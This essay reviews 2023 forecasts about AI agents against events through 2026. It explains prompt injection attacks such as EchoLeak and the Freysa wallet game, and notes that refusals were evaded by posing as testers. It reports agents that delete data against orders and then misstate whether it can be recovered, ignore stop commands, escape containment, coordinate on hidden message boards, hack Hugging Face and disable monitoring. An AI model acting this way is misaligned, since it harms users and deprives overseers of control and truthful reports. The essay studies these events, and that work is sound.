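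Most people who make an agent do not start with open-source code. In November 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT subscribers build custom chatbots by describing them in conversation, and Microsoft sells similar tools that require little or no programming. According to Microsoft, more than 80 percent of the Fortune 500 had active agents made with its tools by January 2026. A company counts even if it has only one small agent in one department, so the figure is little evidence of how much work the agents did or how dependable they were. Forecast 7 correctly predicted that such services would exist and would work mostly through conversation.

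Forecast 8, that chatbots would commonly start an agent in response to a request, was also right. In July 2025, OpenAI added an agent to ChatGPT that worked on its own virtual computer and chose among a text browser, a visual browser and a command line, according to the company's description quoted in Gary Marcus's *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (2025). Users had to switch this agent on, but by then ChatGPT and its competitors also responded to harder questions by running a series of searches, reading the results and changing course, often without the user asking them to search. A chatbot that does this is an agent in the sense that it chooses its own actions over many steps.

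Searches like these illustrate forecast 9, that people would come to treat a growing class of actions as single steps. Writing a sourced summary of a dozen web pages took an afternoon in 2022 but only one request by 2025. Connecting two programs was also becoming a single step for people with a good coding agent. The forecast was right, though the class was still small at the end of 2025 and it was hard to guess which actions it included.

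Forecast 11 was that pressure to deploy agents and give them more authority would build after a slow start, and this was also right. Very little happened in 2023 and 2024, but by late 2025 Microsoft was launching Agent 365, a product for companies that have trouble keeping track of their agents. Its customers had registered nearly 40 million agents by July 2026. People are pushed to give agents more authority because an agent that stops to ask about every small action saves little time. An agent is therefore most useful when it can act without asking, which, as Second Thoughts points out, is also when it can do the most harm.

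Forecast 13, that many people would let agents assign them tasks and plan their days, was wrong. People mostly wanted to assign tasks to agents instead. The closest product from a large company was probably ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025 to prepare a morning briefing from the user's chats and, optionally, their calendar. It was initially available only to subscribers paying $200 a month, and it made suggestions more than it assigned tasks. OpenClaw and similar assistants could change this, but their popularity in 2026 is not evidence that many users let them plan their days.

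### The "year of agents" and the economy

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. With five months of the year left, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued that this was not happening. He had predicted in January that agents would be endlessly hyped and unreliable outside very narrow uses. As evidence, he cited a test of basic bookkeeping in which errors built up from month to month, and a simulated company in which agents failed at up to 70 percent of some tasks. He argued that language models imitate the words people use while doing a task without understanding what it involves, so every extra step is another chance for a serious mistake. He doubted that reliable agents could ever be built on them.

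In the first days of 2026, Cal Newport acknowledged in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that coding agents were impressive, but wrote that nothing equivalent had appeared for other kinds of work. He described ChatGPT's agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate site. He also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought "the Decade of the Agent" was a more accurate name than the year of the agent.

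The sceptics were mostly right about 2025. For Altman's forecast to come true, companies' output had to change visibly, and outside software it hardly did. Newport slightly understates the year's progress, though, by counting Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the achievements of "previous years". Claude Code became generally available in May 2025, and the current Codex came out the same month.

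Their case is much weaker after 2026. Agents are a large and growing part of Anthropic's business, so its run-rate revenue is a rough guide to the timing, although the company sells its models in many forms. The figures up to the end of 2025 come from SaaStr (2026), an industry blog. The last figure comes from Anthropic's filing with the US financial regulator, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

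| Date | Claude Code | All of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Not yet released | About $1 billion |
| Mid-2025 | Unknown | $4 billion |
| End of 2025 | About $1.25 billion at most | Over $9 billion |
| February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | $14 billion |
| June 2026 | Over $14 billion (unofficial) | Unknown |
| End of July 2026 | Unknown | About $65 billion |
| End of October 2026 | Unknown | About $81 billion |

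OpenAI's Codex reached 20 million weekly users in August, according to Huxiu, although that count may include a related agent for office work. Marcus's exception for "very narrow use cases" now has to include one of the fastest-growing businesses in history. His claim that language models can't support reliable agents also looks wrong for software, where people give agents tasks that take hours. Newport was right at the time that success in coding had not spread to other work, but that same month Anthropic released Cowork, which uses the technology behind Claude Code for general office tasks.

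Part of the sceptics' argument still holds, because spending on agents doesn't show how much value they produce. Second Thoughts, which is enthusiastic about agents, concedes that much of the energy people put into them goes into getting better at using them. It also cites the economist Tom Cunningham's point that people use AI for "cadillac tasks", which would take a long time by hand but have little value. A company that counts the hours such tasks would have taken as time saved will overestimate its gains.

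Zvi guessed that economic effects would begin with a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if such a model took a long time to arrive. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, 22 months after the post, so his fallback date of about April 2024 applies. That date was too early, because agents brought in almost no revenue that spring. Devin, introduced in March, was still open only to selected users.

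The first half of the guess held up better. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in the same week as GPT-4.5, and substantial revenue followed within the year. This was partly luck, since Claude Code ran on a different model that Anthropic had trained for this kind of work, and GPT-4.5 was never important for agents. Still, Zvi was broadly right that agents would start to matter about half a generation after GPT-4. In 2025 the effects were already "economically important" for software companies, but less clearly so for the American economy as a whole, since $9 billion is about 0.03 percent of its annual output.

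### Virtual worlds

The last group of forecasts came from a paper that researchers at Stanford and Google published the same week as the post. They filled a small simulated town with 25 characters, each controlled by the model behind ChatGPT and given a short biography to start with. The scaffold kept a written record of everything a character saw and did. Before each decision, it retrieved the most recent, important and relevant memories. From time to time, it also had the model draw broader conclusions from the memories and write a plan for the day.

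The researchers made one character, a café owner, want to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days she invited others, the news spread to about half the town, and five characters turned up at the right time. Zvi noted that the town had no economy and nothing to push characters to acquire resources or power. He expected commercial versions soon and thought they would be enlightening and great fun.

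Forecast 21 was partly right. The first worlds appeared when Zvi said they would, but the popular one missed its date. In August 2023 the researchers released their code, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released AI Town, a kit for building similar worlds. No popular game followed within the year or in 2024, and none had clearly arrived by the end of 2025. The nearest candidate is inZOI, a life simulation in the style of The Sims, which sold a million copies in its first week in March 2025. Language models control its characters only in an optional, experimental mode, and most buyers probably bought it for the graphics and the character editor. People did want to talk to AI characters, but they did so one at a time in apps such as Character.AI, which had around 20 million monthly users.

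Forecast 22, that such worlds would provide good data on power-seeking and show an agent taking one over, was wrong. The most ambitious experiment was Project Sid, in which the start-up Altera put up to 1,000 agents into the game Minecraft in 2024. The agents took different jobs, voted on taxes and spread a parody religion, but none came to dominate. In June 2025 the media company Every had language models play each other at Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe through alliances and betrayal. OpenAI's o3 did best, largely by deceiving its rivals. This is closer to what Zvi forecast, but Diplomacy requires players to pursue conquest. He had already said in the post that AI could win at Diplomacy, and that a game designed around taking over would be less convincing than one in which an agent discovered the strategy by itself.

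In forecast 23, he predicted that versions of these worlds would become the best-known use of virtual reality, and that virtual reality would grow greatly as a result. Both parts were wrong. The best-known uses were still games such as Beat Saber and Gorilla Tag, which have no language-model characters. The market research firm Counterpoint estimated that headset shipments fell by 12 percent in 2024, their third straight annual decline, and they fell again in the first half of 2025.

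## Agent incidents and the case for building weak agents early

Zvi assumed that agents would hurt some of their users, and he singled out prompt injection as a likely cause. The programmer Simon Willison had already named the problem in September 2022, seven months before the post.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page an agent opens as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the same network processes all of them. Developers put markers around each part and train the model to give the user's words more authority than a stranger's, but this is only a learned tendency, which an attacker can overcome with the right wording. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed that by sending commands and data separately, which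 isn't possible with a language model because it has only one input channel.

Developers also can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a web page, because agents often need to follow some of them. In April 2023, for example, AutoGPT installed Node by following directions it had found online.

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could exploit it by sending someone an email with hidden instructions, even if the recipient never opened it. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents, follow the instructions, and leak material from the documents to the attacker. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it before Aim published, and said it had affected no customers. The attack depended on Copilot having private data, text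 from strangers, and a way to send information out. Willison calls this combination a "lethal trifecta," and almost any assistant that handles email has it.

Models have become harder to fool. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic reported in November 2025, a single attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. But an attacker can send 100 emails for almost nothing, and the success rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one in 100 would almost always succeed, so the model seems to resist some attacks consistently.

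How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on the setting. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in one coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen with safeguards on, an attacker given 200 attempts succeeded 57 percent of the time. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and real attackers may find methods that the testers did not.

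Forecast 14 was partly right. Prompt injection became a major problem, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. But Zvi also wrote that careless users had a "high probability" of regretting it, and there is little sign of that. Millions of people let agents browse the web or read their email in 2025, but most publicly known attacks were demonstrations by researchers. Some victims may never have noticed that they were attacked.

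### Losses and careless deployments

Zvi wrote that he would laugh when people lost cryptocurrency this way, and an early case was a game in which players tried to talk an agent into giving up its money. In November 2024, the developers of Freysa gave an agent control of a crypto wallet and instructed it never to release the money. Players paid a fee for each message, and most of the fees went into the prize. On the 482nd attempt, a player convinced the agent that its function for paying money out was meant for receiving it, and won about $47,000. Nobody was really harmed, since the players knew what they were paying for, but the game showed that a written instruction provides little protection.

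The best-known accident of 2025 caused more alarm, although it cost less money. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the blog SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. In July the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company then began automatically separating test databases from live ones, which software companies had treated as basic practice for decades. Replit had sold its agent to many people with little programming experience before adding this safeguard. Forecast 16 was therefore right that at least one widely used system would be deployed in a way that it should not have been.

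A clearer example came in February 2026, when Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its history to stay within the model's context limit, and it lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting emails and continued after she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she ran to her computer and shut it down. Ordinary users will make this mistake too, since even an alignment researcher did.

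Forecast 15 was partly right. People did use agents foolishly, and some of the cases became public. But Zvi expected losses to rise by orders of magnitude, and the known cases up to the end of 2025 show no such trend. In the Replit accident, eight months after Freysa, Lemkin probably lost a few hundred dollars in fees and some work.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 does not change this verdict, even though the thieves took about $6.3 billion, more than 100,000 times the Freysa prize. Zvi had in mind people who hand money to an agent and lose it, whereas this was mainly a conventional theft in which an AI tool was one of several weak points. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers, and Binance's own investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews. The thieves also hijacked one of Binance's AI tools, but the security executive Ori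 Segal argued in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), in The Jerusalem Post, that none of the other steps needed AI.

### Agents off the leash

Forecast 12 was that people would push for agents to put their goals ahead of morality or avoiding harm to others. In 2025 many programmers did something milder by letting agents act without asking permission. Claude Code has a setting that skips all permission requests, which Anthropic named "dangerously skip permissions". People used it because they found the requests tiresome, not because they particularly wanted a less moral agent.

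In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets, with the agent doing most of the work. The group got around the model's refusals partly by pretending to test the targets' defences.

At the end of 2025 the forecast was partly right, because most of the pressure to disregard harm came from people who were already breaking the law. The forecast was right by early 2026, when pressure also came from a government. The US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and labelled the company a supply-chain risk when it refused.

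### An agent that nobody can stop

Forecast 20 was that people would set such agents loose on the internet by the end of 2023. ChaosGPT could be seen as an early example. In April 2023 an anonymous user ran AutoGPT in "continuous mode", which carries out commands without asking for approval, and gave it the goals of destroying humanity and achieving immortality. The program searched the web for the most destructive weapons, posted about a Soviet nuclear bomb on Twitter, and tried to recruit another AI agent, but that agent refused.

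ChaosGPT ran without supervision, but its owner could have stopped it by pressing Ctrl+C, and OpenAI could have stopped it by cutting off its access to the model. Twitter soon suspended its account. An agent that nobody can stop needs a model and a computer that no owner or supplier can take away. In practice, it would probably have to copy itself to new machines and pay for them.

OpenAI tested some of these abilities in GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The tasks included setting up an open-source language model through a cloud computing account. According to the system card, GPT-4o completed some of the steps but scored 0 percent on the full replication tasks over 100 trials. Publicly available models in 2023 were no better at these tasks, so an agent that year could hardly have kept itself running against its owner's wishes.

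A person could still have set one up deliberately, and something like this happened in late 2024. The AI company Nous Research and its partners gave an agent sole control of a Twitter account for a week by locking the password inside secure hardware. This kept people from taking over the account, but whoever ran the hardware could still switch the agent off.

Models have since improved at the separate skills involved. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests whether models can obtain computing power, copy model weights and keep a copy running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It still had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies, and the institute concluded that current models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves.

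Forecast 20 was wrong. Zvi missed the date, and the event had still not happened by the end of 2025.

### The argument for weak agents

Zvi argues for welcoming AutoGPT on the premise that people will turn language models into agents whatever anyone advises. He would have preferred models that only answer questions, which he called Plan A. People could first ask such a model how to become smarter, then work out how to build agents safely. But Plan A fails once someone runs the model in a loop, and he concluded from AutoGPT that someone always would. ChaosGPT convinced him that people would also give agents the worst instructions they could think of.

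The next premise is that agents are only as dangerous as the models inside them. If people build agents from weak models now and from slightly stronger ones later, the danger rises gradually. If everybody waits, someone will eventually build the first agents from a far more capable model, and they will be powerful from the start, a problem known as the agent overhang. Gradual exposure should also leave time to correct mistakes and produce what Zvi called fire alarms, events that reveal a danger while it is still survivable.

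A reader on LessWrong objected that the first premise rested on almost no evidence except AutoGPT itself, because nobody had seriously tried restraint. Safety researchers had offered only weak resistance, and people in AI policy were not calling for a ban on such programs or for OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT's plugins. The criticism was fair in April 2023. The money that companies have since made from agents suggests that voluntary restraint would have failed anyway, but it doesn't show what an early legal ban could have achieved.

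Another worry is that early agents attract investment and so speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. Paul Christiano, who founded the organization that METR grew out of, addressed this in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023). He noted that companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, a small extra investment could later produce a sudden jump in agents' abilities. Improving agents now would leave fewer easy improvements for later.

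Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day in 2023 through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he thought anything from zero to 0.9 days was reasonable. He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much, or more, once AI was very powerful, because researchers could then study real failures and governments would be paying attention. On these figures, the later gain roughly cancels the earlier loss. Christiano leaned towards thinking the effect was positive, but he advised against speeding up agents as a way to improve safety. He was more confident that evaluators should publish what agents could do.

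Christiano also liked agents built from scaffolds because people could read and check their individual steps. He thought such agents might become as useful as a person before serious reward hacking appeared, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers intended. A commenter on his post doubted this and expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning over whole tasks. Developers largely did so, and OpenAI later named reward hacking as one of the causes of its worst agent incident.

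### The alarms of 2026

In May 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model got around the restrictions meant to keep them offline and apart from one another. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping late that month and let the evaluation run. The agents had also begun leaving each other messages on a message board. According to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, OpenAI happened to clear the board when it opened a security incident on July 5. The response team didn't know the board existed, and the agents had another one within three days.

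Some of them then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the tests they were taking. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked for a review of only one week, July 7 to 13, so the outside investigators did not examine the decisions made in May.

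In June another OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

These events support part of Zvi's argument. Agents had become more capable over three years instead of all at once, and when they did something alarming, the damage was limited. But AutoGPT probably had little to do with this. OpenAI and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to train agents anyway, and GPT-4 was too weak for anyone to have built a powerful agent from it.

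The early public agents also taught people little that would have helped here. Replit's customers learned to keep backups and limit permissions, but they had no reason to think about hundreds of agents working together inside an AI company, on a model that nobody outside could use. OpenAI's agents got out during a test of dangerous abilities, and Zvi came closer to this danger in his remarks on experiments. He wanted people to test at every stage how much damage agents could do, but he warned that testing whether an AI could take over a game would not be entirely safe, because the AI might get out through the people it talked to.

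Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, doubts that the alarm was real, arguing that OpenAI simply failed to restrict its agents properly and that journalists repeated the industry's story about how powerful the agents were. OpenAI's containment was certainly poor, but that doesn't explain why so many agents joined in. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the agents also used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, which is hacking by any ordinary definition.

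### Whether the alarms changed anything

A fire alarm is only useful if people respond, and the first warnings got little response. OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

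In the 2023 post, Zvi suggested a way to make alarms harder to dismiss. He quoted Masad, whose company's agent later deleted Lemkin's database, as saying that the ultimate test for an agent was to make money. Zvi asked whether anyone would state in advance that an agent passing such a test would make them worry about human extinction. Without such a commitment, people can interpret each new event however suits them.

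The response after the breach was more serious. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". California wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The lawsuit is a direct result of the breach, but so far it has changed nothing by itself.

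Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence than it looks. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

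The best evidence of a policy change comes from OpenAI. After the breach, it published technical reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. By then it had also shelved a model that fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI gave something up to take these measures, so they are more than public relations. They had not solved the problem by October, when OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

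In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) found some good practical steps in OpenAI's plan but thought the company was wrong to treat the problem as mostly "prosaic". OpenAI could repair its test environment and watch its agents more closely without finding out why hundreds of them joined an attack nobody had asked for.
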